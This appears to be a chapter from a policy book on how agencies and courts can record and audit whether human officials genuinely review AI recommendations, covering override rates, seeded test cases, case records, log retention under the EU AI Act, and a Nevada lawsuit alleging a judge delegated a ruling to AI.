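Statistics on a team's work can show whether its officials generally catch errors. A claimant who disputes a refusal also needs evidence about her own case, which only a record made at the time can provide.

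### The override rate

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that officials do not follow. It is easy to calculate, and a rate near zero looks like proof that nobody is checking the outputs.

Suppose the software from the earlier benefits example, which got 13 per cent of 10,000 claims wrong, now only recommends outcomes and officials make the decisions. The table compares three teams of officials. The first reviews carefully, catching 80 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly overturning 2 per cent of its correct outputs. The second overrides the software just as often but picks the cases at random. The third overrides 1 per cent of cases, and all of its overrides are correct.

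| | Careful reviewers | Random overrides | Rare but perfect overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 1,214 (12.1%) | 1,214 (12.1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Machine errors corrected | 1,040 | 158 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 174 | 1,056 | 0 |
| Decisions still wrong | 434 (4.3%) | 2,198 (22.0%) | 1,200 (12.0%) |

The first two teams have the same override rate, yet one cuts the errors by two-thirds and the other adds almost 900. When a claim has only two possible outcomes, each override either removes an error or creates one. With *o* for the override rate, and *e* and *c* again for the machine's error rate and the share of its errors that officials correct, the earlier formula becomes

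error rate after review = *e* + *o* − 2*ec*.

With *e* at 13 per cent and *o* at 12.1 per cent, the final error rate could range from 0.9 per cent, if every override is right, to 25.1 per cent, if every override is wrong.

A very low override rate is more informative. Officials who override 1 per cent of outputs can correct at most 100 of the 1,300 errors, or about 8 per cent, however carefully they read. But an outsider can draw this conclusion only if she knows that the machine's error rate is 13 per cent. If the machine were wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, perfect reviewers would also override 1 per cent of outputs.

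The agency therefore has to publish a measured error rate next to the override rate, and have experienced adjudicators decide a sample of the cases again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to look for rubber-stamping. Agreements separate the two teams just as well as overrides do, though managers tend to look at overrides because something seems to have happened in those cases. Of the outputs the careful reviewers followed, 3 per cent were wrong, compared with 13 per cent for the random team, which is the same as the machine's own error rate. A sample of 400 agreements would easily distinguish the two teams. The adjudicators should also decide some of the overridden cases again. In the careful team 86 per cent of overrides were right, compared with 13 per cent in the random team.

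Officials and agencies can game an override rate. If a manager sets a target of 12 per cent, officials can meet it by rejecting every eighth recommendation, which would produce results close to those in the middle column. An agency can also inflate the rate by counting small edits to a drafted letter as overrides. A tool that only summarises, such as the Home Office's, has no override rate because a summary contains no recommendation to reject.

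### Review time and files opened

Review time is most useful for showing that an official did not read the whole file. An official who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour to read a 50-page interview transcript with 300 words on each page. If she first saw the transcript four minutes before she signed the decision, she did not read all of it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, because the recorded time can include interruptions such as phone calls.

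Review times across many cases are stronger evidence than the time spent on any one case. Officials who read their files should take longer over 50 pages than over five, and longer still when two documents conflict. An auditor who finds that a team spends about 90 seconds on every file, whatever its length, has good reason to suspect that nobody reads the long ones.

Recorded review time is misleading if it covers only the last session. An official may have interviewed the claimant on Monday, read the reports on Tuesday and signed within a minute on Wednesday. The software should add up all the official's sessions on the case. Officials can also easily inflate the figure by leaving a window open, and a minimum time encourages this. If an agency requires ten minutes per case, it will probably record many reviews of just over ten minutes.

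A log of the documents an official opened is better evidence of what she could have known. If a refusal depended on a medical report that she never opened, she relied on the machine's account of it or on a guess. In the Home Office pilot, such a log could have shown how much of each transcript caseworkers opened when they had a summary.

An official can open a document without reading it. If she learns that the agency counts openings, she can click through 30 pages in 20 seconds, although timestamps would reveal that. The log may also miss reading that did happen, for instance if she worked from a printed copy. An auditor should ask an official how she read the case before treating an unopened report as evidence against her.

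### A view recorded before the machine's output

An agency can find out whether an AI recommendation changed an official's mind by withholding it until she has read the file and recorded a provisional view. She then sees the recommendation and makes her final decision. Review times and logs don't show whether she changed her mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this method among its remedies for over-reliance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a study of AI in software security, gives the statistical reason. If a reviewer sees the AI's verdict before forming her own view, her errors are no longer independent of the AI's, so her check is less useful.

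Suppose an official records provisional views on 1,000 claims and differs from the machine on 200. She then switches to the machine's answer in 140 of these and keeps her own in 60. Someone who saw only the final decisions would calculate an override rate of 6 per cent and might conclude that she hardly thinks for herself, although she initially disagreed in 20 per cent of cases. Experienced adjudicators then decide the 200 claims again.

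| | Machine was right | Official's first view was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She switched to the machine's answer | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| She kept her own view | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

She would have been wrong in 110 of these cases if she had ignored the machine and in 90 if she had always followed it. She was actually wrong in 60, having given up a correct view in 45 and kept a mistaken one in 15. Gaube and colleagues call this result synergy and treat it as the most demanding standard of effective oversight, above merely detecting errors. The table does not show cases in which she and the machine made the same mistake from the start. Finding those requires sampling the other 800.

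This method saves little reading time, because officials must reach a view before seeing the recommendation, and saving time is often why the agency bought the software. An official can also defeat the purpose by typing "refuse" without opening the case file and waiting for the recommendation to appear. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the recommendation in a random tenth of cases. Officials then cannot choose which cases they take seriously, and the agency can compare their decisions with and without the recommendation, much as the Dane County bail trial did.

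For a summarising tool, the agency could withhold the summary in the same random tenth of cases and have the caseworker list the three or four decisive facts from the transcript. Comparing the list with the summary would show what the summary left out and what the caseworker missed.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known machine error that the agency places, unannounced, among an official's real work. The agency can take a closed claim whose correct outcome it has established, replace the machine's output with a wrong one, change the identifying details and put the claim in the official's queue. Someone must intercept the resulting decision before a letter goes out. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists a similar option, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

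Seeded cases, which contain deliberate errors, test directly whether officials catch mistakes, and an agency can run them without waiting for an appeal. However, it needs a fair number of them to get a reliable result. If a team catches 40 of 50 errors, its catch rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An individual who catches eight out of ten might have a true rate between about 44 and 97 per cent, so a manager should not discipline or promote anyone on such a result.

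An official who rejected every recommendation would catch every seeded error, so the agency also has to report how often officials overturn correct recommendations. It can estimate this rate from the sample of re-decided cases.

The choice of errors matters most. Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures its effect when one AI system writes code and another checks it. The ratio divides the checker's miss rate on the first system's own flaws by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws. A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means the checker is more likely to miss the first system's own flaws than the seeded ones.

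The same can happen with officials, because some files are hard for everyone. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard. The machine is wrong in 2 per cent of the easy ones and 24 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 13 per cent. An official misses 10 per cent of errors in easy files and 50 per cent in hard files. If the agency spreads its seeded errors evenly over both kinds, she catches 70 per cent of them. But she catches only 53 per cent of the machine's real errors, because most of those are in hard files. As a result, 6.1 per cent of all claims contain an error that nobody catches. Multiplying the machine's average error rate of 13 per cent by her 30 per cent miss rate on seeded errors gives only 3.9 per cent, so Ghanem's ratio is about 1.6.

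An agency can avoid most of this by building its seeded cases from errors the machine made, as found in the sample review, in roughly the same proportions. Invented errors are easy to produce but also easy to spot. For example, an official could catch a refusal that gives the claimant's age as 430 without reviewing the case carefully.

Officials may also recognise seeded cases by an old date or a claimant who appears in no other database, and then warn each other. Managers are tempted to seed easy errors so that they can publish a high catch rate. An outside auditor should therefore choose the cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training also use cases known to be wrong. The training cases must differ from the seeded ones, or officials will remember the answers.

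### Reasons that cite the file

An official can also show her involvement by writing down why she followed or rejected the output and which page of the case file supports her reasons. A reviewer can check a page reference in a minute. If the page does not contain what she claims, she either misread it or did not read it.

Many agencies ask officials for reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. If explaining an override takes three minutes and agreeing takes one click, an official with 60 recommendations to review has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the claims. The ICO's audit toolkit expects organisations to log the reasons for each override and, separately, the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring a reason for agreement as well, which removes the difference in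 effort.

Written reasons are weak evidence that a human decided, because a language model can produce them, with page references, in seconds. Even without a language model, an official can copy the system's reasons into the record. An auditor should therefore look for something in the official's reasons that was not in the output, such as a conflict between two reports that the summary did not mention. The absence of such a detail does not prove that she approved the output without considering the case, because a good summary may have covered everything that mattered. For a handful of cases each month, a senior colleague could also ask the official to explain in conversation a decision she made the previous week. Whether she can say what made the claim difficult will usually show whether she considered it or just pasted in a paragraph.

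### What the record of a case should contain

Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who work across law and computer science, use the term "reviewability" for what these measures have in common. They treat automated decision-making as a process that involves both people and software and extends before and after the individual decision. An explanation of the model covers only part of it. They propose breaking the process into its technical and organisational steps and identifying, for each step, the records a reviewer would need to judge whether the agency acted lawfully.

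For a benefits system, the early records would include why the agency chose the software, what tests it ran and who set the threshold for a fraud flag. The later ones would include complaints and corrections. Robodebt shows why these records matter. A perfect record of one debt would have shown that the software averaged a woman's income, but not who had approved averaging or what legal advice they had.

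The case record documents an individual decision so that someone who was not there can reconstruct what the machine produced and what the official did.

| Field | Why a later reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| System version, including the instructions given to a language model | To link the case to known faults in that version |
| Input data as they stood that day | To find a false fact, such as a payment counted twice |
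| Output and any confidence figure, word for word | To know what the official could have relied on |
| What the official saw, and when | To check whether she had the facts other than through the machine |
| Provisional view, where the agency collected one | To see whether the output changed her mind |
| Final decision and time | To confirm that she acted before it took effect |
| Reasons for following or departing from the output | To test them against the file |
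| Name and authority | To know whether she could have decided otherwise |

Software can fill in most of these fields, so the official types only her provisional view and her reasons. The confidence figure belongs in the record even if it is unreliable, because seeing "94 per cent confident" on the screen may have influenced her.

### Two records of one refusal

The two invented records below concern the same claim for a disability benefit, which is available to people who cannot walk 50 metres. The claimant's file contains 30 pages of medical evidence. Both officials refuse the claim, as the machine recommended.

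| Field | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, instruction set 17 | Version 4.2, instruction set 17 |
| Input | Claim form, doctor's letter, physiotherapist's report | Claim form, doctor's letter, physiotherapist's report |
| Output | "Refuse. Doctor's letter: can walk 200 metres." Confidence 87% | "Refuse. Doctor's letter: can walk 200 metres." Confidence 87% |
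| Documents opened | Form 10:02, letter 10:06, report 10:11 | None |
| Provisional view | 10:19, "Probably refuse. Report is newer than the letter and less favourable." | 10:20:03, "Refuse" |
| Output displayed | 10:20 | 10:20:04 |
| Other steps | 10:24, call to claimant, six minutes | None |
| Final decision | 10:34, refuse | 10:20:40, refuse |
| Reasons | "Agree, but letter is two years old. Walking test in January: 120 metres with one rest (report, p. 22). Claimant confirms this is typical." | "Agree with recommendation. All evidence considered." |
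| Authority | May grant or refuse alone | May refuse alone; needs a manager's approval to grant |

These two decisions count the same in an override rate, and they would count the same in a check of outcomes, since the refusal may well be correct in both. But the first official decided the claim herself. She found a newer document that the machine had not relied on, asked the claimant about it and reached the same result on better grounds. Judging by the record, she would very probably have granted the benefit if the walking test had shown 40 metres.

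The second official would have refused either way. He entered his provisional view before opening anything, so it is worthless. Part of the problem appears in the field for his authority, which shows that he can refuse with one click but has to involve a manager to grant. If an agency disciplined him but kept that rule, his successor would probably produce the same record.

A determined official could forge the first record by opening each document, waiting, and asking a chatbot to write a paragraph, but this would take almost as long as reading the file. She would also have to invent the telephone call, and both the claimant and the phone system's records could show that it never happened. Claimants should therefore receive the output and the reasons from their own record.

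### Storage and reruns

Some agencies may hope to save storage by keeping only the inputs and rerunning the program if anyone complains. This works for a fixed-rule program, as long as the agency has also kept the old version and the data as they stood at the time. The data are easy to forget, but an employment register changes constantly, and a rerun on today's register may approve someone who was refused last year.

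Rerunning a language model cannot reliably show what output the official saw, even when the agency has kept everything it can. As the tests on split appeals showed, the same model can give different answers to identical text. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model since the decision, and an agency that rents a model cannot keep a copy. If the tool searches for guidance before it answers, the search may now return different documents. The agency must therefore store the output, along with the instructions and any passages the search returned. Rerunning the model 20 times can still show whether the stored output was typical.

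The agency can also make changes to old records detectable. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the text of each record, and altering a single letter produces a different hash. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one. If a manager later adds reasons to a refusal, the hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, so the agency should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the national auditor, every day.

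This protects a record only from the moment the agency stores it. If an official writes false reasons on the day of the decision, the stored record will preserve them.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. This duty starts in December 2027, like the other high-risk duties for benefits and courts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

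The logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act mainly record what the machine did. An agency could comply by logging every recommendation its software made and still have no evidence that an official opened a file. The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. Oddly, the Act does not require this when an agency refuses someone income support.

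Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. Other laws may require longer, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Six months is too short for benefits decisions. Michigan finished its wider review of MiDAS two years after the program had stopped deciding cases unattended, and Carney's first ruling against Robodebt came about two years after the pilot began. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had nothing left to review in either case. Agencies should keep each case record at least until the time for every appeal has run out, and keep a random sample for longer so that they can investigate faults discovered late.

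British guidance addresses the human's role more directly. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) tells organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision. That person must meet the criteria for meaningful involvement in every case, so ad hoc spot checks are insufficient. Checking one automated refusal in 20, for example, leaves the other 19 to the machine. An agency can still reasonably audit a sample of agreements, even one in 20, if its officials have considered every case. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026).

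Courts have begun to treat such arrangements as evidence that a human decided. LOTI describes an Austrian case in which record-keeping, routine human scrutiny, training in independent assessment and discussing the outcome with the person affected all counted against classing decisions as solely automated. These facts are a sensible place for a judge to start, but they describe how an organisation works and would not help a claimant whose own official ignored the training.

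A British bill would have required public authorities to generate logs automatically and ensure that final decision-makers could challenge a system's output. It passed the House of Lords in February 2025, but LOTI thought it unlikely to go further without government support.

### Objections from officials

Officials may reasonably object that this monitoring is surveillance. A system that records when they open each page also records when they stop working, and a manager given review times to detect rubber-stamping can use them to demand faster work. The monitoring would then cause the rubber-stamping it was meant to detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a related point about authority, that a throughput metric must not harm the careers of officials who override the system.

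Agencies should limit what they record and who can see it. Managers need only team figures, and a named official's log should stay closed unless someone challenges the decision it records or an auditor selects it at random. The documents opened and the times recorded are enough to distinguish the two officials above, so agencies do not need keystroke counts, webcams or eye tracking. Seeded cases deceive staff, so the agency should tell everyone that it uses them, but not when. It would be better to put these limits in a staff agreement or a regulation, since officials would be right to distrust a manager's promise alone.

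Critics also complain, often rightly, that records turn into form-filling. A compulsory text box produces sentences like "All evidence considered", and the official who types them has less time for the evidence. If the software fills in the other fields and the official spends two minutes on her view and reasons, the records for 10,000 claims take about 330 hours, or a fifth of one official's working year. That seems a modest amount of time for disability or asylum claims. For a check of income against a fixed limit, the list of payments and a named official are probably enough. An agency could also ask for full reasons only in refusals and in a random sample of approvals.

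### Objections from judges

Judges have stronger objections. If a justice ministry could see how long each judge spent on each file, it could put pressure on those whose rulings it disliked. Judges also deliberate in confidence so that they can try out a view and abandon it, and a recorded provisional view is part of that deliberation. If the losing party could obtain it, every change of mind would become a ground of appeal, and judges would soon record nothing until they were certain.

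Courts should therefore not collect provisional views in live cases. Judges who want to know how a tool affects them can volunteer for an exercise with closed files. In real cases, it would be enough to record which approved tool the judge or her staff used, what they entered, what it produced and when. This describes the tool's contribution without recording the judge's thinking. The court should hold the record, away from the ministry, and an appeal court should be able to inspect it where a party raises a specific doubt.

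Even this record would reveal some of the judge's deliberation, because a question put to a chatbot can show what worried her. The appeal court could read it privately and tell the parties only what is relevant to the doubt they raised. Judges already accept that others may examine their written reasons, and a paragraph that a model drafted and a judge signed deserves much less secrecy than the judge's notes.

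### A judge accused of delegating to AI

*Phillips v. Parlade*, decided by a federal court in Nevada on 12 August 2026, shows what a party faces without such a record. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued the state judge in his divorce case. He alleged that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence", without any human thought, and that her ruling was therefore not a judicial act.

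Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that the judge had denied five of Phillips's motions together as frivolous because they lacked the words "memorandum of points and authorities", which local rules require. Phillips replied that the motions did include this heading, though not in capital letters. He argued that a machine had missed it and a human reader would not have.

The federal court dismissed the case because judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits, except for acts that are not judicial or that they clearly had no jurisdiction to take. To decide whether the act was judicial, the court asked whether it was a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a pending case and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function," the court wrote. This test does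 not depend on who or what did the thinking, so even conclusive proof on that point would not have saved Phillips's claim.

The court did not decide whether the judge had used AI. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that the judge relied on AI. The heading is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk or a case-sensitive text search could also have missed it. A language model is, if anything, less likely than a simple search to miss text because of capitals. Phillips was also an unpromising plaintiff, since the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) describes the suit as at least his tenth in federal court over state proceedings, none of them successful.

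The judge's immunity from being sued does not protect her ruling from an appeal. An appeal court could compare the motions with the local rule and correct a mistake without knowing who made it. Delegation matters more when the ruling is defensible on its face, as when a judge with discretion over custody signs a machine's choice. The losing parent then has no error to point to and can complain only that no judge exercised the discretion. The only evidence of that is in the court's own computers.

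That evidence is hard to obtain. In December 2025, a federal judge in Washington held that a federal records law does not cover the federal courts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Tosses Trump-Aligned Group’s Bid for Judiciary Records* (2025). The ruling does not bind state courts, which have their own rules, but it shows that litigants cannot assume that government records laws apply to the judiciary. In another case, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, did explain mistakes in a docket entry, which he blamed on a law student, and banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that he gave this explanation in reply to a letter from a senator, which few litigants can arrange.

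A record of the narrower kind could have shortened the Nevada dispute. A reviewing judge could have checked whether anyone had run the five motions through an approved tool and, if so, whether its output contained the mistake about the heading. A log with no entry would not have ruled out the use of a chatbot on somebody's own phone, but it would have given the accused judge better evidence than her word alone, and a parent with a more serious complaint a place to start.
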